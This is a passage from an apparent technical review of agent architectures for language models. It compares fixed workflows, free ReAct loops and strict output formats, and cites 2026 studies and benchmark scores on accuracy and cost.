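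With GPT-4o-mini, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 across six benchmarks, compared with 80.3 for AFlow, a system that searches for a good workflow by trying many. Almost all of the difference comes from one set of mathematics problems, on which Meta-Agent scored 69.6 and AFlow 56.2. On the other five, Meta-Agent averaged 85.3 and AFlow 85.1.

A test on DROP, a set of reading questions that require arithmetic, shows more clearly how much checking contributes. Removing the verification step from the construction phase lowered the score from 82.7 to 75.6, below the 78.5 that the same model scored when simply asked to reason step by step. Without checking, then, the generated structure was worse than none. However, all these scores come from single runs, and the behavioural check still relies on one model's assessment of another's output.

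### Fixed workflows against free loops

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They built a fixed workflow for each of 19 tasks and compared it with a ReAct loop that had the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1) and tools. The workflows averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the ReAct loops averaged 0.56 and cost $1.66.

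The workflows did best where the task follows known rules. They scored 0.75 against the free loop's 0.32 on questions about financial reports, and 0.50 against 0.15 on tax calculations. The free loop did better on seven tasks, including date puzzles and customer service for a shop. But the researchers had spent about six weeks tuning the workflows, while the free loop used a default prompt. The result therefore shows the value of putting task knowledge into a system beforehand, but not necessarily of fixing the order of steps.

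A fixed procedure can even remove the need for a model. Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite some of the workflows based on where they failed. For a meeting-planning task, it wrote an ordinary program that searched for the solution. The program made no model calls and raised the score from 0.37 to 1.00.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) compares two ways of pairing a manager model with a worker model to fix software. The pair succeeded 53 per cent of the time in a simple loop, where the manager had to judge when to stop exploring and commit to a repair, and 62 per cent of the time in a pipeline whose code controlled these transitions and limited the rounds. Fixed automation can also be more consistent than an autonomous agent. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), fixed automation classified medical exams with 98.90 per cent accuracy. An autonomous agent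 reached 96.49 per cent, and its accuracy changed by 3.5 percentage points between two rounds on the same patients.

More structure does not always save work. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports that, in two runs with Opus 5 that settled on the same files, a simple loop cost about 40 per cent as much as a multi-agent workflow. Results also vary by task. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), Fu, Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same tools in each of several designs. Jarvis, which has four fixed stages, solved 46.67 per cent of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching and reading files, while a single agent solved 37.58 per cent and used more tokens. On ten other benchmarks, which mostly need no search, Jarvis averaged 69.32 per cent and the single agent 76.65 per cent.

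### When the prior is wrong

A prior that excludes the right answer can make a system wrong in every run, and more iteration won't help. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that favours a hypothesis by 100 to 1 raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, but no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

The usual reply is to let evidence extend the prior. In the flash-sale example, the original graph lacked the link between the gateway and the processor because nobody had registered it. EoG found the link in the records of failed calls and added it. But Jha and colleagues' guarantee for their method holds only if the relevant data exist, the model judges each component correctly, and a path of known or discovered links leads from the alerts to the origin. If a missing link leaves no trace in the data, EoG will probably identify the wrong component as the origin or reach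 no conclusion.

Dividing the work badly can also do harm. On simple questions about a table of penguins, Kumar and colleagues' fixed workflow scored 0.63 and the free loop scored 0.72, while a single call to the same model without tools scored 0.93. If the council fixes its list of comparable towns in advance, the agents should still be able to propose a missing town for a person to add.

### Do fixed workflows hold back stronger models?

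A workflow that compensates for a model's weaknesses may hinder a model that doesn't have them. *OOPMAS* (2026) compares AFlow's fixed workflow with a system that writes a new one for each question. With GPT-5-nano, a weak model, the fixed workflow scored 65.4 per cent and the generated workflows 51.0 per cent, because the generated workflows were unreliable. With GPT-5.2, the generated workflows scored about 27 points higher than the fixed one.

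The mobile-phone agent in *MAPLE* (2026) follows a playbook of rules learned from experience. The rules helped smaller models, but they helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash little and sometimes made their results worse. The paper attributes this to the rules discouraging exploration, which strong models use to recover from unclear screens. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) likewise found that added structure helps most when it can correct a model's errors, and that with a stronger model it may disturb answers that were already right.

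Software repair has moved in the same direction. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Agentless, an earlier system, fixed bugs better with three set stages than agents did by planning freely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a survey of coding agents, reports that a more recent agent with a deliberately minimal design solved about 74 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. It also cites an experiment in which tools and long-term memory improved a coding agent, while changes to its written instructions alone made it worse. This fits EoG's result that software can enforce a procedure that a prompt only describes.

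*ReCreate* (2026) argues that any single design limits what a model can do. Five designs built around the same model solved 184 software issues between them, while the best single design solved 147. Some of that 37-issue gap may exist only because five attempts were made instead of one.

However, the results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) contradicted the paper's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the design around them. On the harder GAIA tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from structured designs than two smaller Claude models did. Its scores with the best and worst designs differed by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The plain loop had a different web tool from the structured designs, which may explain part of the gap.

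Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the structure supplies. A playbook that tells a strong model which button to press replaces a judgement the model can make itself. EoG's controller keeps records and sets the order of inspection, which helped even Gemini 3 Flash, the best model without guidance. Developers should therefore retest a workflow whenever they change the model, and remove the parts that no longer help.

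### What strict formats cost

A required message format also fixes part of the process in advance, and a model that can't follow it may fail before it reaches the task. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, in which a model first recruits a team by listing a set number of agents in a set format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, format errors, which left the system with no final answer, made up 57.44 per cent of the failures on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 52.89 per cent on a broad test of knowledge.

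Newer models make fewer such errors, but formats can still reduce their accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to solve hard mathematics problems either in free text or in JSON, a format that programs can read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent, largely because its longer JSON answers ran into the token limit. On problems from a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

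Fan reports no parsing failures in any condition, but the scoring program could fall back on the last number in a response if it found no usable JSON answer. An agent waiting for a message in a set format may have no such fallback.

*The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models and found that structured output lowered accuracy for most open-weight models but hardly at all for recent closed ones. The effect also depends on whether a system only requests a format or blocks every token that would break it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), blocking lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 on the older Llama-3.1-8B.

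Blocking can also turn a visible failure into a hidden one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that a strict answer format lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.3 points and raised its share of correctly formatted but wrong answers by 31.6 points. Software would have detected a malformed answer, but it would pass these wrong answers on to the next agent.

Format errors on the scale of AgentVerse's are therefore probably a problem with small or older models. The evidence is indirect, because these newer experiments test single answers and none repeats the AgentVerse analysis with a current model.

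A model can recover most of the lost accuracy by reasoning in free text and converting its answer afterwards. In a separate set of runs, this raised Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 54.3 to 82.0 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for free text alone. The council's writer could likewise draft freely and then fill in a form with the town, the year, the figure and the source passage for each claim. The form would need to allow "not found", so that a writer without a passage needn't make one up.
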